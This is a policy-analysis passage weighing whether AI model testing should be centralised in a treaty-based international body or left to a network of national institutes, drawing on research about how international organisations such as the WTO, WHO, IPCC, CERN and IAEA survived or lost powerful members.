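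The best-known international case is the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets individuals take their own government to an international court. Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) uses the negotiations of 1949 and 1950 to explain why governments would agree to this. The main supporters of binding enforcement were new democracies, which feared that undemocratic forces at home might return to power and wanted to lock democracy in. Established democracies supported non-binding declarations but joined dictatorships in opposing binding enforcement. Moravcsik argues that a government binds itself when reducing future political uncertainty is worth more to it than the sovereignty it gives up.

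A treaty has held governments to their commitments, at least in Europe. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's exclusion of gay people from its armed forces, the British government immediately said that it would comply. But individuals with a grievance bring cases under the European Convention on Human Rights, and many national courts apply the convention themselves, so a government that wants to ignore it has to oppose its own citizens and judges. A treaty on AI testing would probably lack this protection, because nobody has a comparable personal claim to see a model evaluation published.

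Moravcsik's rule also suggests that the governments with the most to contribute to AI testing, the American and the British, would be reluctant to sign, because they lead long-established democracies, the kind he found lukewarm. A government that supports testing and expects to lose the next election has a motive to lock it in, but it may be too weak by then to get a treaty approved. Kiesow Cortez suggests another motive, which is that politicians may bind themselves through an international agreement to resist electoral pressure from narrow groups. A minister facing complaints from a national AI company could say that the treaty left no choice.

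The statistical support for the lock-in theory is disputed. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* argues that earlier tests of the theory, including Moravcsik's, do not allow firm conclusions because they mostly examined decisions that did not necessarily give an international body real authority to monitor governments and publicise what it found. This matters here because monitoring and publishing are what a testing body would do.

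### What a treaty would change

At present a minister can close an institute, or withdraw it from the Network, by issuing an instruction. A treaty can require notice, and a departing state remains a member and owes its dues until the notice period ends. If that period is one year, a government elected for four can leave with three years of its term remaining. One year's notice would stop a government acting on impulse but only delay one determined to leave. Only a notice period longer than a term of office would give voters the chance to reverse the decision before it took effect.

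Making exit harder may lead states to demand vetoes. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* summarises a study of founding treaties, which found that exit clauses and vetoes act as substitutes. Members that can block decisions have less need of a way out, and vice versa. Treaties were also more likely to contain one or the other when the founders differed greatly in power, as states do in AI. If a treaty made it hard for the United States to leave, American negotiators would presumably ask for a veto, which would let their government interfere without leaving.

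A central body would also be funded differently. In many international organisations, a formula sets each member's contribution, and members owe it whether or not they liked the past year's work. If the formula fixed contributions for several years, a new finance minister would inherit a debt and could not simply leave the institute out of the next budget. Nobody can force a state to pay, but testing is cheap by government standards. A few other members could cover an American contribution the size of CAISI's budget, though they could not replace American models so easily.

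Staff would have stronger protection, because no single government could remove an international body's employee as the White House removed Collin Burns. Yet governments would still bargain over the top posts and lend their own officials to fill others. They would also decide who receives a security clearance, so they might never admit a foreign evaluator to a classified test.

Staggered appointments slow down a takeover of the board. If nine members serve six-year terms, with three seats falling vacant every two years, then even if all the governments turned against the body at once, they would need two rounds of appointments to gain a majority. This works well against brief hostility, but it does little when one powerful government stays hostile for eight years, and it cannot stop that government from withholding money in the meantime.

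Leaving a treaty is also more embarrassing than closing a national institute, because the government breaks publicly with its partners instead of making a domestic decision that few people abroad will notice. Lall expects states that break an organisation's rules to harm their reputations, and the harm may spread to other subjects on which they want agreements. But a government that has campaigned against international bodies may welcome the publicity.

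*Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) suggests that an informal network can offer protection of its own, contrary to what the comparison so far assumes. It argues that states often choose informal bodies because these let independent officials in powerful countries keep their autonomy abroad and help politicians bypass domestic opponents. It supports this theory with a dataset of formal and informal organisations created since 1950. The Network fits the theory quite well, since technical staff wrote evaluation guidance together while their ministers argued about other things.

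Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, add that states use informal bodies instead of formal ones when they want more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. Ambiguity helped the Network when it changed its name. If the word "safety" had been in the first article of a treaty, the governments would have had to amend the treaty, ignore it or lose a member. But this kind of protection works best while powerful people are not paying attention, as CAISI's staff found. Once they start paying attention, an informal network has no rule to invoke.

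### Independence on paper and in practice

Lall makes the most serious case against relying on treaty design. He argues that the main threat to international organisations comes from the states that created them. Before an organisation exists, each state expects to gain from cooperation and supports the common aim. Later, circumstances change unexpectedly, and states try to use the organisation for narrower national ends. A country can solve a similar problem at home by creating an independent central bank, because courts enforce the law that protects the bank. No court or police force reliably stops a state from interfering with an international organisation, and other states seldom agree to act together to stop it.

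States know this when they write the rules, so they try to balance the organisation's freedom against their own control. They often misjudge the balance because they cannot foresee every conflict. Changing the rules usually takes more than a simple majority, so governments bypass them, and practice departs from the written rules. Lall therefore expects an organisation's formal autonomy to be only weakly related to its autonomy in practice. By autonomy he means that officials set the agenda, no single state can veto decisions, and states do not control all the money.

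His example is two United Nations food agencies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization. Both have nearly universal membership, a mandate to promote food security and about 4,000 staff. In both, states elect about a quarter of the members to the executive body for three-year terms. Yet in official evaluations by the British and Australian governments, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest rating among fifty organisations and the Food and Agriculture Organization the fifth-lowest, so something other than formal structure must explain the difference. Lall tests his explanation on 53 organisations, using government ratings and a survey of staff, and reports evidence for it. However, he measures how well organisations perform, which is related to, but different from, whether they can survive a hostile government.

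He thinks technical complexity can give an organisation real autonomy, which lends some support to the case for a central body. When officials need years of training to do the work, governments struggle to propose alternatives or to see whom a decision will hurt. Evaluating advanced AI is surely complex enough to have this effect. But complexity protects the content of the work better than its publication, since nobody at the White House had to understand CAISI's tests to stop the reports.

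The other source is alliances with outside groups, such as companies, charities and other international bodies. Allies can lobby governments, publicise interference and provide their own money. Lall says they will do so only if they cooperate closely with the organisation, share its aims and have enough resources to make a difference. AI developers have the resources, and a testing body would have to work closely with them, but their aims sometimes differ from its own, particularly when a test delays a product. Civil society groups are more likely to share its aims but have far less money. Lall's later book also concludes that states cannot reliably create autonomy by writing it into an organisation's rules.

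### New ways to fail

A central body could fail in ways that ten separate institutes cannot. Cihon and colleagues call this brittleness and warn that a centralised arrangement "might break before it bends". The features that keep an institution stable also make it slow to adapt when the problem changes. The International Labour Organization, for instance, struggled to reform its participation and rulemaking in the 1990s. AI changes much faster than labour relations, and a treaty that defined dangerous models by a level of computing power might be out of date before it came into force.

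Cihon and colleagues also fear that if a prominent AI body failed publicly, it would discredit later and better proposals. A body that survived without achieving much could be worse, because governments could point to it whenever someone suggested a replacement. Cihon and colleagues recommend periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which an arrangement lapses unless members renew it. These are sensible protections against a bad design, but they weaken the body's insulation from politics, because a hostile government can end the work by doing nothing when the arrangement is due for renewal.

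A body is captured when the organisations it is supposed to watch, or one powerful member, come to control it. Centralisation can make capture easier, since a company needs to lobby only one office, and Cihon and colleagues cite the undue influence of companies on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They admit that centralisation can also make capture harder. A rich company can afford to send people to ten capitals, while a charity may manage only one. I would call the two arguments about equal if many companies were involved, but the few AI developers that matter here already deal with every important institute. Having a single target would save them little, which weakens the argument against centralisation.

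A central body that decides by consensus is more likely to be paralysed than captured, because every member has a veto. If its evaluators found a serious fault in a new model, the developer's home government could block publication of their report in every member country. In a network of national institutes, that government could block only its own institute's report, and another institute that had tested the model could still publish. Majority voting in the central body would remove the veto, but it would also give an outvoted government a reason to leave.

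An organisation that relies on one large contributor has a reason to soften its conclusions before anyone complains. A testing body would depend even more on the states where developers are based, because it would need the developers' models as well as the states' money. If the US government told American companies to stop cooperating, the body could keep its building, staff and legal immunities but have very little to test except open-weight models and models from other countries.

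Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, draw the opposite conclusion from these dangers and defend the present patchwork of AI bodies. They compare it with the internet, where data can take another path if one connection fails. They argue that duplication among AI bodies similarly protects against failure at any single point, and that overlapping efforts serve as natural experiments, some of which work better than anyone expected.

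The comparison with the internet holds for testing methods, because if one institute loses interest in evaluating AI agents, another can carry on with the same manual. It doesn't hold for access to models, because the internet can reroute data over many connections, but Kenya's institute cannot take over a classified American evaluation of an unreleased model. For such evaluations, the Network already has one or two points of failure, much like a central body.

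### Ten institutes against one body

A worked example shows how the benefits of a central body trade off against its dangers. The numbers are all illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

If a network has ten institutes that do equally valuable work, and each has a 20% chance of losing that work in one political cycle, the expected loss is 20% of the total. If the ten risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one institute's work is about 89%, and the chance of losing all ten institutes' work is about one in ten million (0.2^10).

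Now suppose the ten governments move the work to a central body. The treaty halves each state's chance of withdrawing its share, from 20% to 10%, but the body has a 5% chance of failing entirely, through capture, deadlock or scandal. The expected loss is 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%. Centralising reduces the expected loss by about a quarter but raises the chance of losing everything from almost nothing to 5%.

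If a state's risk of losing its work is *q* in the network and *r* in the central body, the expected losses are equal when the central body's chance of whole failure is (*q* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). With *q* at 20% and *r* at 10%, the chance of whole failure would have to rise from 5% to more than about 11% before the network was also better on average. Lall's objection is, in effect, that *r* will be closer to *q* than the treaty suggests. If the treaty reduces the risk only to 15%, the break-even point drops to about 6%, and a central body with a 5% chance of whole failure is only slightly better on average than the network.

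The network's great advantage is its tiny chance of total loss, which depends on the ten institutes' risks being independent. Elections in different countries are separate events, but governments adopt ideas from one another, and most of the developers are in one country. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a common shock, such as a shared loss of interest, that ends the work everywhere. If each institute's total risk stays at 20%, its separate risk is about 15.8%. The expected loss is still 20%, but the chance of losing everything rises from one in ten million to 5%.

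A shock that large would probably destroy the central body as well. If the shock comes on top of the body's own 5% risk of failing, and the treaty halves the separate risk to 7.9%, the body's expected loss is about 16.9% and its chance of total failure is just under 10%. Correlation therefore makes both arrangements riskier, but it also greatly reduces the network's safety advantage. The central body is now only about twice as likely as the network to lose everything, compared with about half a million times as likely without the shared shock.

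The comparison instead favours the network if the central body cannot survive without one particular state because that state controls access to the models. If there is a 10% chance that this state leaves, on top of the body's own 5% risk of failure, the chance that the whole body fails is 14.5%. That is above the break-even point, and the expected loss rises to about 22%.

| Illustrative assumption | Network: expected loss | Network: chance of losing everything | Central body: expected loss | Central body: chance of losing everything |
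|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent political risks | 20% | 1 in 10 million | 14.5% | 5% |
| 5% chance of a shock to all | 20% | 5% | 16.9% | 9.8% |
| Central body needs one key state | 20% | 1 in 10 million | 22% | 14.5% |

The last row is somewhat unfair to the central body, because the network would also lose more than a tenth of its value if the American institute closed. But it still shows the argument's main weakness, which is that halving nine states' risk of withdrawal does little good if the tenth can bring down the whole body by leaving.

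The record suggests that political shifts in different countries are partly correlated. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes, and both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names that year. They diverged in 2026, when only the American institute came under much tighter political control. Two countries over three years are too little evidence to establish a correlation, but they count against assuming that political shifts would affect the ten institutes either independently or all at once.

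Expected loss also leaves out recovery time. A new government can reopen a national institute by funding it and hiring staff, although it may have trouble getting the old staff back. Governments would need much longer to rebuild a failed treaty body. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, as Cihon and colleagues point out. An interruption of that length in AI testing would cover several generations of models, so a small chance of complete failure should count for more than it does in an expected-loss calculation.

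### What voters would lose

Elections exist to change what governments do, though the discussion so far has treated political change as a hazard. If voters choose a party that promised to spend less on AI testing, or to test for different things, a treaty that prevents the change works as its designers intended but also frustrates the voters. Moravcsik describes binding human rights enforcement as "overtly nonmajoritarian" and says it challenges ideals of democratic self-determination as well as state sovereignty.

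Democracies let some protected bodies, such as courts and central banks, restrain elected governments, and most voters seem content with that. The usual defence is that a majority may bind itself in calm times against things it would regret doing in a hurry. This defence is easier to accept when most people agree with the rule, as they do with a ban on torture. There is no such agreement on AI risk, where people who accept the same test results still disagree about how much danger justifies delaying a useful product.

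Insulating a body from politics preserves a bad mandate as reliably as a good one. Moravcsik notes that governments have used the same technique to stabilise autocracies, citing the Concert of Europe and the Comintern. If states had founded a central AI body in 2025, they might well have given it the narrow security mandate that the British and American governments then preferred. People who want safety testing to cover bias and discrimination would have found that mandate harder to change than a minister's instruction.

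An independent body can also go wrong without political interference. Some scholars, whose work Lall reviews, argue that international officials use their freedom to enlarge their budgets and influence, or come to treat rules as ends in themselves. Lall thinks this danger is exaggerated, because officials usually need good results to keep their funding. Even so, citizens cannot vote international officials out, and would find it harder to complain to a treaty secretariat than to a member of parliament.

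The democratic objection is weaker against protecting test results from politics than against protecting decisions. A treaty that stops a minister from suppressing an evaluation helps voters judge their government, because they learn something the minister would have hidden. But voters lose a choice they had before if a treaty lets foreign officials decide whether a company may release a model. The democratic case is therefore strongest for protecting the staff who run the tests and their right to publish, while leaving each elected government to answer for what it does with the findings.

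## How other international bodies fared when a powerful state turned against them

Governments have founded more than 500 international organisations since 1815, and political scientists have statistically analysed much of the record of what happens to such bodies when their members change their minds. If the only measure is whether an organisation still exists, the results favour the idea of a central body more than Lall's scepticism would suggest.

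### Which organisations last

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that 218 (39%) of 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 had ended by 2015, at an average age of 23. She counted only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, criteria the Network would probably not meet. About half of the organisations that ended had lasted less than 20 years. A treaty therefore does not guarantee that an organisation will last, and the risk of ending is highest in the first three decades.

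She then used survival analysis to compare how quickly different kinds of organisation end, holding their other features constant. Her estimates imply that the risk of ending was about 40% lower for technical and scientific bodies than for otherwise similar economic organisations. Many of the technical bodies that did end had a successor or merged into another body. If those cases count as survival, the risk for technical bodies was about half that for economic organisations, while the risk for security organisations was about 80% higher than for economic ones.

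An AI testing body could belong to either group. Measuring what a model can do is technical work, but the American and British governments have both pushed their institutes towards national security, the subject with the worst record. Of the 47 international organisations that existed in 1914, 16 did not survive the First World War and the decade after it, and only two of those were among the 19 technical ones. But a technical body can survive and still be unable to do much if its subject acquires military value. Armies moved by rail, and France and Germany struggled for control of the body that standardised railway equipment across Europe. Its members were practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938.

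A secretariat for standardising drug names fared worse. It was young, had nine member states, and stopped work when the war cut travel and funding. The World Health Organization (WHO) took over its intended job after 1948. The Network, which has ten members and no secretariat, looks uncomfortably similar to this earlier body.

In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) studied which features of an organisation's design help it last. They sampled 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014, chosen at random within each region and subject, and added a few prominent ones such as the UN and NATO. Of the 150, 36 had died without a successor, 16 had been replaced, nine had become part of another body and 89 were still alive.

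Small staff size was the only feature that clearly predicted an organisation's death. In the models that include all the other explanations, the risk of dying was 77% to 89% lower for organisations with more than 50 permanent staff than for smaller ones, depending on the period. Only four large organisations in the sample had died. The League of Nations ended because of a world war, the Rhineland Commission because of German rearmament, and the Soviet bloc's economic council because the Cold War ended. The fourth case, perhaps the most relevant to AI, was a bureau for computing policy that died because its field changed and it faced competition from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

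Two problems weaken the staffing result a little. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the organisations without them had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation with no exact figure as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, which could exaggerate the link between small staffs and failure. They also accept that powerful states may give more staff to the bodies they intend to keep. Still, their explanation is plausible, because officials broker compromises, find new tasks and raise money elsewhere. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to pay more and stayed open.

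If the result holds, a central testing body should employ a substantial number of its own evaluators from the start. Fifty would be affordable, since that is about twice the staff of a typical established institute in 2024. A secretariat of five that depends on borrowed staff would have the formality of a treaty but little of its protection from political change.

Debre and Dijkstra also expected flexible treaties to help organisations survive, but found that clauses on withdrawal, amendment and expiry made no significant difference. This is mild evidence against relying too heavily on treaty drafting, though they recorded only whether a treaty had a withdrawal clause, not how much notice it required. Compared with organisations that decided by consensus, those that used majority voting were at greater risk of dying in their first ten years or so and at less risk afterwards.

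### Existing without doing much

All these figures count an organisation as alive if it has an office and meets now and then. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, applied a stricter test to 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. To count as alive, an organisation had to meet at least once a year, and its members had to trade with one another at least as much as would be expected from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. Organisations that met but whose members traded less than that were classed as zombies. About 52% of her observations were of living organisations, 38% of zombies and 10% of dead ones.

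Trade is a rough measure because it depends on much besides the organisation, and Gray concedes that some of her zombies may have done useful work on other subjects. Even so, zombies outnumbered dead organisations by nearly four to one. If something similar is true of other fields, political hostility or neglect usually leaves an organisation that still meets but achieves little. An AI body in that state would publish evaluation manuals and hold conferences, but no developer would let it test anything new.

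Gray found that live organisations tended to have staff who could act independently in practice, and headquarters in places where capable people wanted to live. She measured each city's appeal indirectly, using the hardship pay that the American government gives diplomats posted there. AI evaluators can earn far more at the companies they would be testing, so a central body would find recruitment even harder than a trade secretariat does. Her example of the Arab Maghreb Union is also relevant to plans for a secretariat that rotates among members. The union stopped convening meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

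An organisation's work can also outlive it. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that governments had closed, and found that legal arrangements or assets had carried over into other bodies in 21 cases. The International Refugee Organization, for example, shaped the design of the UN refugee agency that followed it. This is reassuring for an AI safety body's methods, records and perhaps staff, but less so for its testing, which cannot wait years for a successor.

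### When a member leaves

An international organisation may be less likely to die than to lose the member it most needs. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) combined records of withdrawals and deaths for 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. In general, a withdrawal did not make death more likely, even when several states left together. Only about 13% of withdrawals were ever followed by the organisation's death, and in 40% of cases the departing state returned.

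After a founding member announced its withdrawal, the organisation's estimated risk of ceasing to exist in the following year was about five times higher, although organisations end so rarely that the true figure could plausibly be from 1.4 to 20 times. Withdrawal by an economically powerful member had no such effect and, if anything, was associated with survival. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining members unite once a difficult partner has gone, or agree to reforms that bring it back.

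The United States would be both a founder and the largest economy in almost any AI body, so these two results suggest opposite outcomes. The second result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it defines powerful states broadly. A state counted as powerful if it was among an organisation's three largest economies or in the richest fifth of its members, which in a body with 190 members includes nearly 40 states. Few of them had so much of the activity the organisation governed that their withdrawal would have left it with little to govern.

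Earlier work by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, covering 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945, found that the main factors in withdrawal were geopolitical. States tended to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when others had already left. Nationalist governments were not generally more likely to withdraw. A central body might therefore be at less risk from a change of governing party than from a divergence of interests that persists across elections.

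von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, now count 488 exits since 1914 and describe them as often strategic, costly and temporary. Temporary can still mean a long time. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, and then announced in 2025 that it would leave for a third time. For a body that looks after heritage sites, a 19-year absence is a nuisance. A testing body that lost the leading developers' home country for even two years would miss most of what it existed to examine.

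### The WTO's appeal court

A government can also stay in an organisation and disable part of it. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body is in effect an appeal court for trade disputes. It has seven seats with four-year terms, and three members must hear each appeal. Governments fill the seats by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment.

The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked all appointments. American officials complained that the judges exceeded their powers, missed deadlines and treated their past rulings as binding precedent. As terms ran out, the number of judges fell from seven to one by December 2019, and the body could no longer hear new appeals. The Biden administration continued the block. About 130 WTO members have repeatedly asked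 to fill the seats, and the United States has refused each time.

The WTO's committees still meet and its lower panels still hear disputes, but a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing to a court that has no judges. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals between governments that have agreed to use it. The WTO easily passes the statistical test of survival, but it has lost the function that made it unusual among international organisations.

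The rule that appointments required consensus was decisive. Staggered terms, which should protect a board from a sudden takeover, only spread the damage over two and a half years. A testing body could avoid this failure fairly easily if its founders let incumbents stay until their successors arrive, or let a large majority make appointments. But the United States attacked the Appellate Body because the judges had used their independence in ways it disliked, and a body of independent evaluators might provoke the same reaction the first time it embarrassed a national champion. The general evidence on whether authority provokes withdrawal is divided. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite one study in which organisations with more authority suffered more withdrawals, and another that found no relationship.

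The substitute court's approach would work poorly for AI, because governments need American help to test unreleased American models. Two willing governments can settle a trade dispute without that help.

### The WHO without the United States

The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current financial year.

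Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO, but Biden cancelled it the following January, before the one-year notice period ended. Trump ordered withdrawal again on the first day of his second term, and the United States left in January 2026, with three years of that term remaining. The notice period had run past the end of Trump's first term, which allowed Biden to stop the first withdrawal, but it only delayed the second. The United States also left without meeting the financial condition for withdrawal. It still owed the WHO about $260 million for 2024 and 2025, which the WHO had no practical means of collecting.

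The United States had been the largest contributor, and other donors were also reducing aid. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and began cutting roughly a quarter of its staff. It was vulnerable because compulsory dues covered only a small part of its spending. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, often for projects the donor had picked, and a donor can stop these contributions without leaving the organisation.

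Much of the World Health Organization's work continued. In May 2025 the remaining governments agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20% and adopted a pandemic agreement, although the United States had stopped taking part in the negotiations. The organisation has thousands of staff, and its continued work broadly supports Debre and Dijkstra's view that organisations with large secretariats are hard to shut down.

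An AI body could learn from the WHO's experience and fund its core work from compulsory dues, but it would lack the WHO's wide range of sources. The WHO needs information about disease from nearly every country, so it keeps most of its sources even if its best-equipped member leaves. The most advanced AI models come from a few private firms in the United States and China, so losing either country could put half or more of the field beyond the body's reach.

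### The withdrawals of January 2026

In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). As a result, a memorandum of 7 January 2026 directed the government to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN and 35 outside it. They included the UN's climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

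The length of the list matters as much as its contents, because the damage to reputation that is supposed to deter a government from leaving an organisation presumably grows more slowly than the number of exits. A government already leaving 65 bodies has little reason to hesitate over another. But the administration did not leave every body, and officials said they wanted to concentrate on standard-setting bodies in which the United States competes with China, such as the International Telecommunication Union. An AI body that wrote technical standards might therefore have been safer from that review than one with "safety" or "governance" in its title.

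The IPCC has little to lose when a state withdraws. It has a small secretariat, pays for its work from voluntary contributions and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review published studies, and governments then approve the summaries line by line. When the American government withdrew, it stopped contributing money and gave up its part in that approval and its right to nominate authors. American researchers can still take part if another organisation nominates them, and scientists elsewhere can still read the published literature, including American studies.

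The IPCC's reliance on published research protected it better than any legal clause could have. An international panel that reviewed published research on AI would have much the same protection, and the UN's scientific panel on AI is roughly this type of body. Testing an unreleased model is different because the evidence stays on a company's servers until the company decides to share it. The IPCC's example therefore supports centralising the assessment of research, but gives very little support for centralising tests.

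### CERN and the loss of Russia

At CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, the members themselves ended cooperation with Russia. Russia was never a member state, but it was an observer, and Russian institutes had supplied people, equipment and money for decades. Cooperation with Soviet physicists had begun in the 1960s and continued throughout the Cold War. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and later decided to let the cooperation agreement lapse in November 2024.

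Around 500 researchers at Russian institutes lost access, although those who moved to institutes elsewhere could continue. Other partners had to replace Russian parts and funds. The council kept a separate agreement with an international physics institute in Dubna, near Moscow, over Ukraine's objections. The collider kept running because the member states own it and pay for it under a formula based on national income, and because Russia, though a valuable partner, controlled nothing the laboratory needed to operate.

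CERN also offers the nearest thing to a direct comparison between national and international funding. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which was under construction in Texas, after the country had spent about $2 billion on it. A year later CERN's members approved the smaller Large Hadron Collider, which is still in use. The international structure was not the only difference, since costs in Texas had risen steeply, but it meant that no single parliament could end the European project in one vote.

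For AI, the comparison with CERN favours a laboratory that builds its own models. This would be expensive, but the laboratory would own the models it studied and could continue if a partner left. A laboratory that borrowed models would be like a CERN whose collider belonged to a handful of companies, which could take it with them if they left. The break with Russia came from CERN's own council, a source of disruption that advocates of insulation tend to ignore. Scientists at a central AI body might likewise want to keep working with Chinese or American colleagues during a diplomatic crisis, but the body's council could forbid it.

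### The nuclear inspectors and their bargain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is arguably the best example of an international body that survived great-power hostility. It was founded in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union were arming against each other, and both were still members when the Soviet Union dissolved and Russia took over its seat.

The IAEA's main inspection work is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many other governments complain that the five have not kept this promise.

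The United States suspended its participation in the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 1982, after a majority at the agency's annual conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. It returned within months. The United States had a strong interest in knowing whether other countries were building nuclear weapons, and no other organisation could send inspectors to find out. The Soviet Union shared that interest, and the two governments had worked together on the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite disagreeing about almost everything else.

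Inspections have been less secure when the inspected state turned against them. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and a few weeks later announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites. In both cases the IAEA continued as before but lost access to the material it most wanted to inspect. That loss of access is a closer parallel to the danger facing an AI testing body than the agency's long survival is.

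The IAEA has therefore been stable less because it is legally independent than because the strongest states wanted inspections, which fell mainly on others. An AI agency would have to inspect the strongest states themselves, because the developers most in need of inspection are in the two most powerful countries, the United States and China. Both would have to accept scrutiny of their own leading companies without gaining restraint from a comparable group of weaker states in return, at least until more countries can build similar models.

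The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers to accept inspections. Under voluntary agreements, each chooses which civilian sites to offer, and the agency inspects only some of them. These agreements are probably the closest nuclear precedent for what Washington or Beijing might accept in AI, and they resemble the voluntary testing agreements that American developers already have with their government's institute.

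## Buy-in: why wide membership and strong obligations pull apart

The more a central AI body asks of its members, the fewer governments are likely to join. Nearly 90 countries have endorsed a declaration on AI that imposes no obligations on them, but no government outside the European Union has agreed to let an international body hold back a model made by one of its own companies.

### What a signature is worth

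Press reports mostly measure the first of the four levels of buy-in (signature, money, access to models and compliance with unwelcome rules), because signatures are public and easy to count. But a government can take part at other levels without signing. Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, yet it coordinates the Network and tests unreleased models. A ranking by signatures would place it below dozens of governments that signed in Paris but have no institute.

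### Many members or strong rules

Every international agreement involves some trade-off between wide membership and strong obligations. Cihon and colleagues think this is especially awkward for a central body, whose main attraction is bringing everyone under one coherent set of rules. They expect that such a body will have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation".

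Their example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with binding targets, so they settled on "pledge and review", in which each country sets its own target and reports on its progress. The president could then join without the Senate's approval. The United States joined, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and has since left again. The other members still work under the weaker terms that negotiators chose in order to include the United States.

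Holding out for stronger terms can also fail. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' emissions, but the United States refused to ratify it. This made the participation of Canada and Japan more important. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that both countries insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb before they would ratify. The US refusal therefore weakened the treaty's obligations as well as reducing its membership. Canada still did not comply. Its emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target, and its government had given up on meeting it.

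Barrett concludes that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially, and that meeting one or two of these conditions is easy. When he wrote, the UN's 1992 climate convention had only four non-members and perfect compliance, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

This possibility is the basis of a well-known objection by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states may comply with treaties because the treaties ask for so little that nobody would gain by cheating. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states obey most of their treaties, although few treaties specify any punishment for breaking them. Some of these scholars had inferred that punishments are unnecessary or even harmful. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define an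 agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, perfect compliance is no evidence that a treaty has achieved anything.

It also doesn't prove that the treaty is shallow. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization's judges ruled against them. The EU then prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. This was buy-in at the highest level, since a powerful state obeyed a rule it would have preferred to break. The ruling came from the WTO's appeals body, which the United States later left without members, so compliance of this kind can also provoke a government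 into attacking the institution that demanded it.

### A model of agreements that nobody can enforce

Nobody can force a state to join a treaty or stay in one, so economists ask which agreements are "self-enforcing", meaning that no member would do better by leaving. Both models in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) suggest that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can improve little on no cooperation.

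A much simplified version uses only two numbers. A state that restrains itself loses *c* and gives every state, itself included, a benefit *b*, which is smaller than *c*. In AI, restraint might mean holding back a new model until outsiders have tested it. The state that does this falls behind its rivals, while every state becomes a little safer. Since *b* is smaller than *c*, no state will do it alone. If *k* states do it together, each loses *c* and receives *kb*, so they will restrain themselves only while *kb* ≥ *c*.

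In an example with 20 states, each state that takes part bears a cost of 7 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. If three take part, each receives 6, which is less than its cost. If four take part, each receives 8 and gains 1 after its cost, while the 16 states outside receive 8 at no cost. None of the four has a reason to leave, because the other three would then lose by continuing and would stop, so the state that left would end up with 0 instead of 1.

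A fifth state would get 3 if it joined (10 minus 7), but it already gets 8 by staying out. If five states had signed, any of them could leave knowing that the other four would carry on. The only stable coalition is therefore the smallest one that gains from restraint. If all 20 states took part, their combined gain would be 660, whereas the stable agreement produces 132, a fifth of that.

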